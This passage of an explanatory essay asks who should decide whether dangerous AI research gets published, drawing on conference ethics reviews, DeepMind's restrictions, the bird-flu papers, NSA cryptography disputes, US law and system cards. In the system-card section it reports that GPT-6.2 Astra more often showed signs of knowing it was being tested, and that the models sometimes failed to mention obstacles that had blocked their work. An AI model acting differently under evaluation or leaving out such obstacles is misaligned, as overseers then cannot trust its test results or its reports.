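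Reviewers were also inconsistent. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If one committee flagged a paper, there was about a 13% chance that the other did too. When two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and they disagreed in another 26%. The chairs ran a keyword search late in the process and found papers with ethical problems that nobody had flagged.

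In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) asked whether flagging a paper changes the research itself. They found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged at ICLR, another leading conference, and that the authors had resubmitted elsewhere or posted in a new version after a rejection or withdrawal.

| What the authors changed after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
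| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Methods, procedures (such as consent or data access), or both | 76 |

Eighty-three percent left the research itself unchanged. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once the paper was rejected. One author told the researchers that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers".

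The 83% probably overstates the failure. Many flags are false alarms, as the 2021 figures show, and give the author nothing to fix. Nishi and colleagues also could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. But even a justified flag has little effect if the next conference's organizers don't know about it, so Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit.

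A conference also has little power to keep a paper secret. Many authors post a preprint before the review ends, and after its decisions ICLR makes every submission public, including those it rejected. Rejection denies the authors prestige, but anyone who wants to misuse the paper can still read it.

### What conferences require in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) still requires a checklist but not a separate section on broader impacts. According to the instructions reprinted in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), it rejects papers without a checklist without reading them, but answering "no" to a checklist question is generally not a reason for rejection.

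Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. Anyone releasing a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it can revoke a published paper that violates the code of ethics.

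Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS still only advise the main committee, which alone accepts or rejects papers, according to the conference's call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS expects to reject papers for gross violations only rarely. The call asked each volunteer to review up to five papers, mostly within two weeks in July.

Other conferences have similar arrangements. ICLR reviewers can tick a box to request an ethics review, and they flagged 1,100 submissions in 2026, up from 107 in 2022. Authors submitting to the main language-technology conferences answer 23 questions, including one about potential risks. ICML (2026) has a policy on impact statements and asks authors to confirm that they have followed its code of conduct.

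After trying ethics review in 2021, the organisers of NAACL, a language-technology conference, concluded that a programme committee was not the best group to do it. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) recommended doing as much of the review as possible before authors submit a paper. A committee with a deadline has little time to learn about an unfamiliar danger.

### What researchers said they wanted

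The best survey of researchers' views on publication is now seven years old. In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered at least part of the survey (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

Most respondents (59%) agreed that institutions should review potentially harmful work before publication, although only 20% agreed strongly. Review was defined as a serious, informed discussion of the ethics of publishing. Respondents were not asked whether reviewers should be able to stop a paper, so the 59% may include many who would object to a veto.

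When asked what authors must share every time, 84% of researchers chose a high-level description of the methods, but only 22% chose the trained model. Researchers in industry and universities gave similar answers. Most respondents could therefore accept something like the staged release of GPT-2.

Zhang and colleagues also asked whom researchers would trust to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, about half the score it got from the American public. They rated OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft higher than other technology companies.

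These opinions predate ChatGPT, GPT-4 and most of the secrecy that researchers now complain about. A newer survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), covers a different question, whether conferences should publish their reviews. Researchers may no longer trust the companies as much as they did in 2019, and the 59% figure may have changed.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

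Companies have much more power over publication than conferences do, because an employee who publishes after being refused permission can lose their job. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, was long known for publishing important work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had made it considerably harder to publish.

Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told a newspaper that the company's new restrictions on publishing research were meant to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and certain papers had to wait six months (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes the delayed papers as ones the company considered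 strategic. Managers blocked some other papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models (ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*).

The most damaging allegation, made by researchers, is that DeepMind held back work showing Google's own models performing worse than others, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). If this is true, the published literature makes Gemini look better than DeepMind's own researchers know it to be.

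DeepMind told the newspaper that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that it did publish work on security flaws after giving the affected company time to fix them. Neither disputed the embargo or the extra approvals. DeepMind could also publish hundreds of papers a year while withholding the few that matter most. One current researcher, quoted by Xataka On, doubted that DeepMind would release anything like the Transformer paper today.

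The company's priorities seem to have kept moving in the same direction. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that over the previous year Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes (PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*).

Outsiders know about the 2025 rules only because employees talked to a journalist. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind staff protested in November 2026 against legally binding limits on what they could say in public. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), some contracts restrict criticism of the company for life. Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts for new employees, but researchers want it to change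 the old contracts too. A scientist who has signed such a contract has good reason to be wary of explaining why a paper was never published, despite Google's assurance.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A company is entitled to trade secrets, but presenting them as a safety measure is a problem because people will then accept secrecy that they would otherwise question. To judge whether safety is the real reason, outsiders can check whether the company also withholds valuable but harmless results, whether it publishes its reasons, and whether the secrecy ends.

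| Case | Does it cover harmless but valuable results? | Did the company give its reasons? | Does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Not obviously; OpenAI published the paper and withheld what others needed to copy the full model | Yes, at length | Yes, after nine months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4, 2023 | Yes, such as the amount of computing used | Briefly, naming competition and safety together | No date |
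| DeepMind's rules, reported in 2025 | Yes, including unflattering comparisons | No, employees described them to a newspaper | After six months for some papers, never for others |
| Microsoft's protein-design data, 2025 | No; the paper is public | Yes | Yes, when the danger has passed |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | Apparently not; Anthropic published other cryptographic results that week | Yes, in general terms | No date |

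The first column is the most informative. An attacker gains nothing from learning that Gemini lost to a rival on a mathematics test, so a company that cared only about safety would have no reason to hide it. Stated reasons are easier to fake, since any company can say it is worried about misuse. An end date helps, but it should depend on the danger. DeepMind's six-month delay would suit a dangerous finding only if a defence took six months to build. A fixed delay on everything strategic is what one would expect from a company that wants a head start.

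A paper showing that Gemini gives better bomb-making advice than its competitors would be both dangerous and embarrassing for Google. The danger would be a good reason to withhold it, and the embarrassment would be a bad one. Outsiders could not tell which reason had decided the matter, so someone who does not work for Google would have to read the paper.

### The bird-flu papers

Governments' best-known dispute over publishing dangerous research was in biology. The H5N1 bird-flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

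The US government, which had funded both projects, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It feared that a terrorist could use those details or that a careless laboratory could let such a virus escape. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in birds, and that vaccine researchers needed the details too.

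The board could only advise, but the journals delayed publishing the papers while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them. They did not find one quickly, because nobody had a list of who should get access and hundreds of people might have qualified. US export rules were another obstacle, because they exempt published research but not details that scientists share privately. Fouchier had also described his work at a conference in September, so some of it was already public.

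In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured eventually publishing the work in full. In March the board examined revised manuscripts, which made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. It then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 votes to six to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

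One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to the government that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. The National Institutes of Health had paid for the experiments and also managed the board, so it had an interest in showing that the work was worthwhile. The dispute led to a new US policy in March 2012, which required federal agencies to look for dangerous projects among those they funded, including unfinished ones.

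The Dutch government went further than the American one by insisting that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether scientists need such licences.

Government review delayed publication by about six months in this case, and the papers then came out nearly in full. The board's first advice may have been wrong, or its pressure may have led to clearer papers and safer rules. Either way, the case shows that officials should set up managed access before they need it. Microsoft and IBBIS had such an arrangement ready when they published the protein-design paper in 2025.

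### The NSA and the cryptographers

The NSA has long tried to influence academic cryptography. Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on codes in secret. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that presenting cryptography research at a conference it was sponsoring could violate weapons export rules. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and the NSA denied having asked him to. Stanford's Martin Hellman still took part in the conference, but he presented two papers on behalf of his students because they had more to lose from a prosecution.

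The government could also impose secrecy on patent applications. In 1978 it issued a secrecy order to George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device. Davida could have gone to prison for discussing his invention. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to negotiate. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials, convened by the American Council on Education, recommended that cryptographers send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The NSA could request changes and explain why, and an author who disagreed could take the dispute to a five-member committee. Submitting papers and following the advice would both be voluntary. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought researchers should not accept censorship of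 any kind.

Many researchers sent their papers to the NSA for review, and it objected to few of them. But the system depended on goodwill and fell out of use as the field grew. In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish an encryption paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Reviewers already had copies, and the activist John Gilmore obtained one and put it on the internet.

The NSA knew things about cryptography that academics did not. In the early 1970s, IBM researchers designing a cipher called DES discovered a powerful attack, now known as differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the attack secret. Academics didn't work it out until around 1990. The public got a stronger cipher without learning why it was strong, while the NSA could keep using the technique against other people's ciphers for more than 15 years.

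This is good evidence that a government can recognise a dangerous finding and keep it secret for a long time. It also illustrates a conflict of interest, because an agency that both makes and breaks codes has a motive to hide attacks that everyone else would want fixed. But the secret lasted at a time when very few people could have discovered it, so it is a poor guide to a time when two companies' models find the same weaknesses within months.

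### What US law lets the government stop

The 1981 system was voluntary largely because it was doubtful whether the government had the power to impose anything stronger. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including scientific papers. Courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, stopping someone from publishing rather than punishing them afterwards. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that it would be unconstitutional to use export rules to make cryptographers get permission to publish their papers.

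In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the leading case on prior restraint, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three because it had not overcome the strong presumption against blocking publication in advance. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Few AI papers would meet that standard, since the harm usually depends on what an unknown reader does later.

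In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The judge acted under a law that makes nuclear-weapons information secret from the start. He reasoned that he could later correct a mistake about free speech but could not undo a nuclear war. Supporters of withholding AI research similarly argue today that some harms can't be undone. Six months after the order, a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the judge was right.

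Governments can also use export controls. A company may need a licence to send certain technical information abroad, or to show it to a foreign employee in the United States. But the main US rules do not cover most published information or *fundamental research*, which is research that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. A professor may therefore be free to post a method on a public website but need a licence to email the unpublished details to one trusted colleague in another country. This makes managed access legally harder than full publication, even when managed access is much safer.

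Computer code is less clear-cut. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued. In 1999 an appeal panel agreed with him that the licensing rule was a prior restraint on speech. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though this did not mean the government could never regulate code. Model weights are a harder case still, because people don't read them to learn the author's ideas.

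The US government has more power over people who have agreed to restrictions. It can classify its own secrets, attach conditions to research contracts, and require intelligence officers to submit their books for approval. Since 1985, its policy has been to classify results of the basic research it funds if they need protecting, and otherwise to leave them unrestricted as far as possible. It can also request voluntary cooperation, as the NSA reportedly did in 2026 with cryptography research at AI companies.

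The US government can move faster against a product than against a paper. It needed six months to decide what to do about two bird-flu papers, but it was able to shut down an AI product overnight. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic on a Friday night to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Sherwood News reported. Some of Anthropic's employees were foreign nationals, and the company disabled the models for everyone. Officials cited national security but gave few details beyond spoken evidence of one possible way around the safeguards.

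None of these constitutional limits applies to private employers, so companies, which have the clearest financial interest in secrecy, also have the most freedom to impose it. Google, for example, can forbid its researchers to publish a harmless paper without having to justify the decision in court.

### Weighing the three

| | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
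| Researchers and conferences | Good on methods, uneven on misuse | Authors want publications and credit | Weeks or months, often after a preprint is out | Public rules, but mostly anonymous reviewers |
| Companies | Best knowledge of their own models, less of biology or crime | They profit from secrecy and from flattering results | Potentially hours | Very little, unless an outsider can see what they withheld |
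| Governments | Best knowledge of hostile states, fewer AI specialists | Spy agencies want to use attacks, and funders defend their projects | Months for a paper, hours for an emergency order | Courts and elections, which work badly when the evidence is secret |

Authors and conferences should decide whether to publish ordinary research, because the possible harm is small and nobody else could handle tens of thousands of papers. They are badly suited to judging the rare paper that someone could use to kill people. A company often has to make the first decision about such a finding because nobody else knows the finding exists, though it should not make the final decision. The company can reasonably delay publication briefly on its own authority, but a long delay should require the agreement of specialists who gain nothing from the delay, such as the shared pool of experts that the Partnership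 on AI suggested.

Governments are most useful where the danger depends on something only they know, such as whether a hostile state is close to the same discovery. Even then they need rules, and the Supreme Court set out conditions that would suit a publication board in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide quickly, must go to court to block a film, and must prove that the restriction is justified. An AI company's internal reviewers could follow the same principles, with an outside panel in place of the court.

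Who should decide also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose ten of 100 papers are dangerous. A cautious panel misses one of them and blocks 20 harmless papers, while a permissive panel misses five and blocks two harmless papers. Each harmless paper is worth $1 million, and a successful attack would cost $1 billion.

| Chance that a missed paper leads to an attack | Expected cost of the cautious panel | Expected cost of the permissive panel |
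|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $21 million | $7 million |
| 0.45% | $24.5 million | $24.5 million |
| 1% | $30 million | $52 million |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why someone might want a government board for virus research and a conference committee for image generators. To get real figures, organisers could have independent specialists secretly mark the dangerous papers in a set of old ones, then give the whole set to a conference committee, a company's reviewers and a government panel. If conference reviewers still agreed on only about one flagged paper in eight, that would be a strong reason to give the dangerous cases to somebody else.

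The best evidence of whether a company can be trusted to decide what to publish would be a sample of the papers it has withheld. An outside panel could read 100 of them and count how many would have helped an attacker. A count of 90 would justify a good deal of trust in the company. If the panel found only ten, and most of the others made the company's products look bad, the company should no longer be allowed to cite safety as its reason for withholding research.

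The NSA could supply similar evidence by releasing the papers it objected to after 1981, along with its reasons and the date someone else published the same idea. Historians could then check how often it was right about the danger and how long its objections delayed publication.

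## What a published risk assessment contains

No matter who decides whether to publish a finding, other people can judge the decision only if they can follow the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the July post about the attacks on HAWK and AES, opens by stating that the attacks "do not currently affect any production systems". Readers could easily check this because nobody had deployed HAWK and the AES attack worked only on a weakened version. Most claims about the risks of AI research need much more support.

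### Seven questions to answer

A useful assessment answers these questions in an order that lets a reader find the first answer they disagree with:

1. What is the team releasing, and to whom?
2. Who could misuse it, and how?
3. What can those people already do without it?
4. What tests did the team run, and how strong are they?
5. What safeguards exist?
6. What risk remains, and how uncertain is the estimate?
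7. What did the team decide, why, and what would reverse the decision?

The hypothetical university that trained a small model to attack computers that lacked the latest updates could have written that the model "might help criminals, but we have taken precautions". That statement would have been too vague for anyone to dispute or learn from.

Specific answers are easier to criticize. The university's model broke into 31% of the test cases, compared with 6% for the best earlier downloadable model. A security engineer might object that criminals also use stolen accounts on commercial models, so they could already do better than 6%. Another might ask how many test cases there were. With 200, the 95% confidence interval around 31% runs from about 25% to 38%, so the improvement is real. But the flaws were all at least three years old, and descriptions of them may have been in the model's training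 data, so it might do much worse on new flaws.

The reviewers also gave a single figure, one year, for how soon a rival would publish. A range such as "three to 18 months" would have been more honest. But they answered the last question well by stating in their notice that a rival's publication would trigger a new review.

### Measuring marginal risk

Researchers most often neglect the question of what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework around it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about models with open weights, but the same reasoning applies to a paper or a dataset. An analyst using their framework should:

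1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out the existing risk, without the open model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what the open model adds after those defences have done their work.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

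Fraudulent emails show why the defences matter. A language model can write a convincing message to a particular victim, but the message still has to get past the email filter, and any harmful attachment has to get past the protections in the victim's browser and operating system. If those defences stop most attacks regardless of who wrote the email, better writing adds less risk than a demonstration of it would suggest.

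Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse. Nearly all the studies described a threat clearly, but most gave little or no evidence of marginal risk. Only one, on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, completed every step. A study of biological weapons asked people to use an altered open model to find out how to obtain the 1918 flu virus, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet, and the participants could probably have found some of what they learned with a few searches.

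OpenAI ran a better-designed test in January 2024. It randomly assigned 50 biology experts and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4 while working through the tasks involved in creating a biological threat. With GPT-4, experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher out of ten for accuracy and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only about 25 experts in each group, the test could easily have missed an effect large enough to worry about. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, so the test is now useful mainly as a template for later ones.

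The framework can miss accumulated risk when companies release models one after another. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the last one. Ten assessments in a row could correctly report a small marginal risk while the total rose by 20 points. An analyst can catch this rise by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date. Readers need that comparison to see how much risk has accumulated, as well as the comparison with today's tools to see what releasing the new model would change.

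### The review of Anthropic's lattice papers

On 16 November 2026, two weeks before it published its lattice papers, Anthropic showed the results to several cryptographers from a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The panel's 21 members serve in a personal capacity. Most are academics, at universities including MIT, Stanford, Cornell and the National University of Singapore, and a few have ties to companies such as IBM or the investment firm a16z. The panel includes Ryan Williams, who had led the checking of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier, and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design both of the standards that the new attack concerned. As a designer of the standards, Lyubashevsky probably knows their weak points well, but he also has a reputation to protect.

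The panel's statement does not list any questions from Anthropic. This matters because a panel asked only "does this break the standards?" could honestly leave out a good deal. The group says it generally advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected and plan for resilience. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group had not explained how it chose incidents or whether it had any formal authority.

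The two standards are ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures. Both are supposed to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's attack adds no immediate risk, because anyone trying to break ML-KEM today would use an earlier attack instead. The new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Against even the smallest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

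#### Why the formula looked alarming

The attack still worried cryptographers because of how its running time grows. The lattices behind these standards are built from k blocks of size n. For a fixed k, the attack takes n^(O(log n)) steps. The O hides a constant multiplier in the exponent, and whether the attack is practical depends on how large that constant is.

Both standards use n = 256. If the multiplier were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, which a large organisation could manage with ordinary computers. If the multiplier were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴. The formula is consistent with either multiplier, so the panel had to estimate separately how much computation the attack needs. It used AI models to help optimise the attack and make the estimate. The panel's statement gives only the rough scale of the result, without the calculation, so a sceptic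 would have to repeat the work from Anthropic's paper.

Doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the exponent in this simplified formula from 64 to 81 times the multiplier, an increase of 27%. If the computation required grew exponentially with n, as cryptographers had expected, the exponent would double. Larger blocks would therefore add much less protection against quantum computers than expected. However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by adding more blocks, not larger ones, so this does not directly make their keys weaker.

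Commentary on the result differed widely depending on which part the writer emphasised. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, a blog post written just before the papers appeared, concluded that people could no longer assume these structured lattice problems were hard for quantum computers, though he noted that the attack was apparently impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce a mistake. These views are compatible because Aaronson was writing about the mathematical reason for trusting the standards, and Ryan about the keys people are using this year.

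#### What the panel expected and advised

The panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. It did not know whether they would lower the cost of breaking the standards or other practical systems. It made these recommendations:

- Organisations should continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.
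- They should use the highest security level that each application can support.
- They should combine methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them, and make each method easy to replace.
- Standards bodies should approve more kinds of public-key cryptography, even if some are less efficient.
- AI laboratories should report which systems they tried to break, which ones resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

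The last of these addresses a gap in the panel's evidence. The panel wrote that Anthropic "said it found no improvement" in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, but Martin's news report presented this as the panel's conclusion. The difference matters because failing to find an attack means little unless readers know how hard someone looked. The statement would be the same even if one system had been tested with a week of computing and another with an hour.

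The panel also noted that other researchers had recently used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices. It reasonably kept these attacks separate from Anthropic's result, but someone deciding whether to trust ML-KEM has to consider every known attack, and an assessment of one set of papers can't cover them all.

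The statement is strong on what attackers could already do but weak on what would change the panel's view. A natural trigger for revising it would have been an improved version of the new attack that needed fewer resources than the best old one. The panel named no trigger, gave no probability for an improvement that mattered, and did not record whether any member disagreed. It did call the assessment initial, and two weeks is a short time to study such a result.

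The panel also caused trouble by listing its members and a forthcoming statement on its website before releasing the statement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, observes that people took the existence of a group formed to calm such situations as evidence of a catastrophe. Publishing the names and findings together would have avoided this.

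#### NIST's response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued the two standards, responded three days later that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It told organisations to aggressively speed up their planned transition, starting with their most critical systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that NIST is also reviewing its older standards and will soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring them.

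NIST agreed with the panel, but its statement is much less useful to a sceptic because it gives no cost estimate and doesn't explain how NIST assessed the papers. Soghoian also points out that the stated confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work, not the separate weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding. Someone who read only the word "confident" could easily have thought it covered both.

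### What a system card covers

AI companies publish their most detailed risk assessments in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the model's training data, its use inside the company, its answers to harmful and medical questions, and its tendency to make things up. It also covers *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules, and *monitorability*, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, contributed their own evaluations. The section on the most dangerous capabilities begins on page 71.

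OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026 with a smaller model called Sol. The biological tests begin on page 7 of the new card, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI rates each model's ability in three areas. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research.

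Most readers of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) will remember its ratings above all, so it matters how fully the ratings answer the seven questions and where readers need the rest of the card.

| Question | How OpenAI answers it for GPT-6.2 Astra | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| What is released, and to whom? | Customers use it through OpenAI's products; a separate section covers use inside the company | Good |
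| Who could misuse it, and how? | Sections on threat modelling, including biological and chemical threats | Good |
| What can they already do? | The ratings do not measure what the model adds to the tools available in November 2026 | Partial |
| What tests, and how strong? | Many tests, with those behind a rating separated from those included for information | Good, but outsiders cannot repeat some of them |
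| What safeguards exist? | Sections on safety training and resistance to jailbreaks | Good |
| What risk remains? | The ratings describe what the model can do, not how likely harm is once the safeguards are working | Left out of the ratings |
| What was decided, and what would reverse it? | OpenAI released the model; a higher rating requires stronger safeguards, but a rating includes no condition for withdrawing the model | Partial |

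OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives a Critical cybersecurity rating to a model that, with suitable tools and access, can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, all without human direction. This threshold is precise enough that an outside tester could try to show whether a model meets it.

A risk rating can be hard to interpret because of the baseline it uses. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI defined High biological capability as giving novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A fixed date keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed. But GPT-6 Astra already had the Critical cybersecurity rating in September, so a hospital can't tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's identical rating whether attackers can do more now than they could in October. To find out, it has to compare the two models' scores on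 the same tests.

Some of the biological tests are well designed but hard to check. For one called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The results were unpublished, so the model could not simply have remembered them. But the sample is small, which makes scores imprecise. A model that predicted 15 correctly would score 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50%, no better than a coin toss, to 86%. OpenAI fairly describes the test as exploratory.

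In another test, Sequitur Research asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Using harmless organisms makes the test much safer to run and describe. But readers have to judge how well success in the simulation predicts success with a dangerous organism in a real laboratory, because the score doesn't measure that.

Good results in tests of a model's behaviour are also weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being tested. Bad results are still informative, and a company has little reason to invent them. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that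 had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

### What reporting standards ask for

A company that designs its own report can leave out whatever is inconvenient. Reporting standards make omissions easier to spot, because readers can check the report against a list of what it should include.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote one for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, *STREAM*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It covers six subjects:

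| Subject | What a reader should be able to find out |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which dangerous ability the test measures, and what score would cause concern |
| Construction and scoring | How many questions there were, who wrote them and how answers were marked |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model was tested, and how hard the testers tried to get its best performance |
| Model performance | The scores, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty |
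| Baseline | How people or other suitable comparisons did on the same test |
| Interpretation | What the company concluded from the results, and what would have changed its conclusion |

Readers can't interpret a model's score on dangerous questions without knowing which version was tested, a detail of elicitation that is easy to overlook. If that version refuses such questions, a score of 5% may reflect the refusals rather than the model's knowledge, and someone who found a jailbreak might get 60%.

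A baseline can change the conclusion just as much. Without one, readers may find a score of 40% on a set of laboratory questions reassuring even when specialists average 30%.

STREAM improves the reporting of a test but not the test itself. A company could satisfy every item while reporting on an easy or irrelevant test, but a specialist would have enough information to notice.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* is much broader and measures what a company discloses about the whole process of building and selling a model. For the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing; the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and what happens after release. Some companies prepared reports for the researchers, who gathered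 public information on the others.

| Range | Scores out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above 60 | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 |
| 35 to 60 | Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 |
| Below 35 | DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |

The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall came from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which scored low. Without them the average would have been about 46, which is still a large drop. The researchers had also revised the indicators, so the two years are not strictly comparable and the 17-point fall is not a precise measure of how much less transparent companies had become.

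A long system card does not guarantee a high score. OpenAI publishes a great deal about its models' dangerous abilities, but the index also counts training data, computing and the effects of a model after release, about which the industry discloses little. The equal weighting of indicators is also debatable, since someone worried about biological weapons would care far more about one indicator on risk testing than about several on labour. Because the index measures disclosure, a company that thoroughly described a dangerous model could still score 95.

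### Reporting a danger without spreading it

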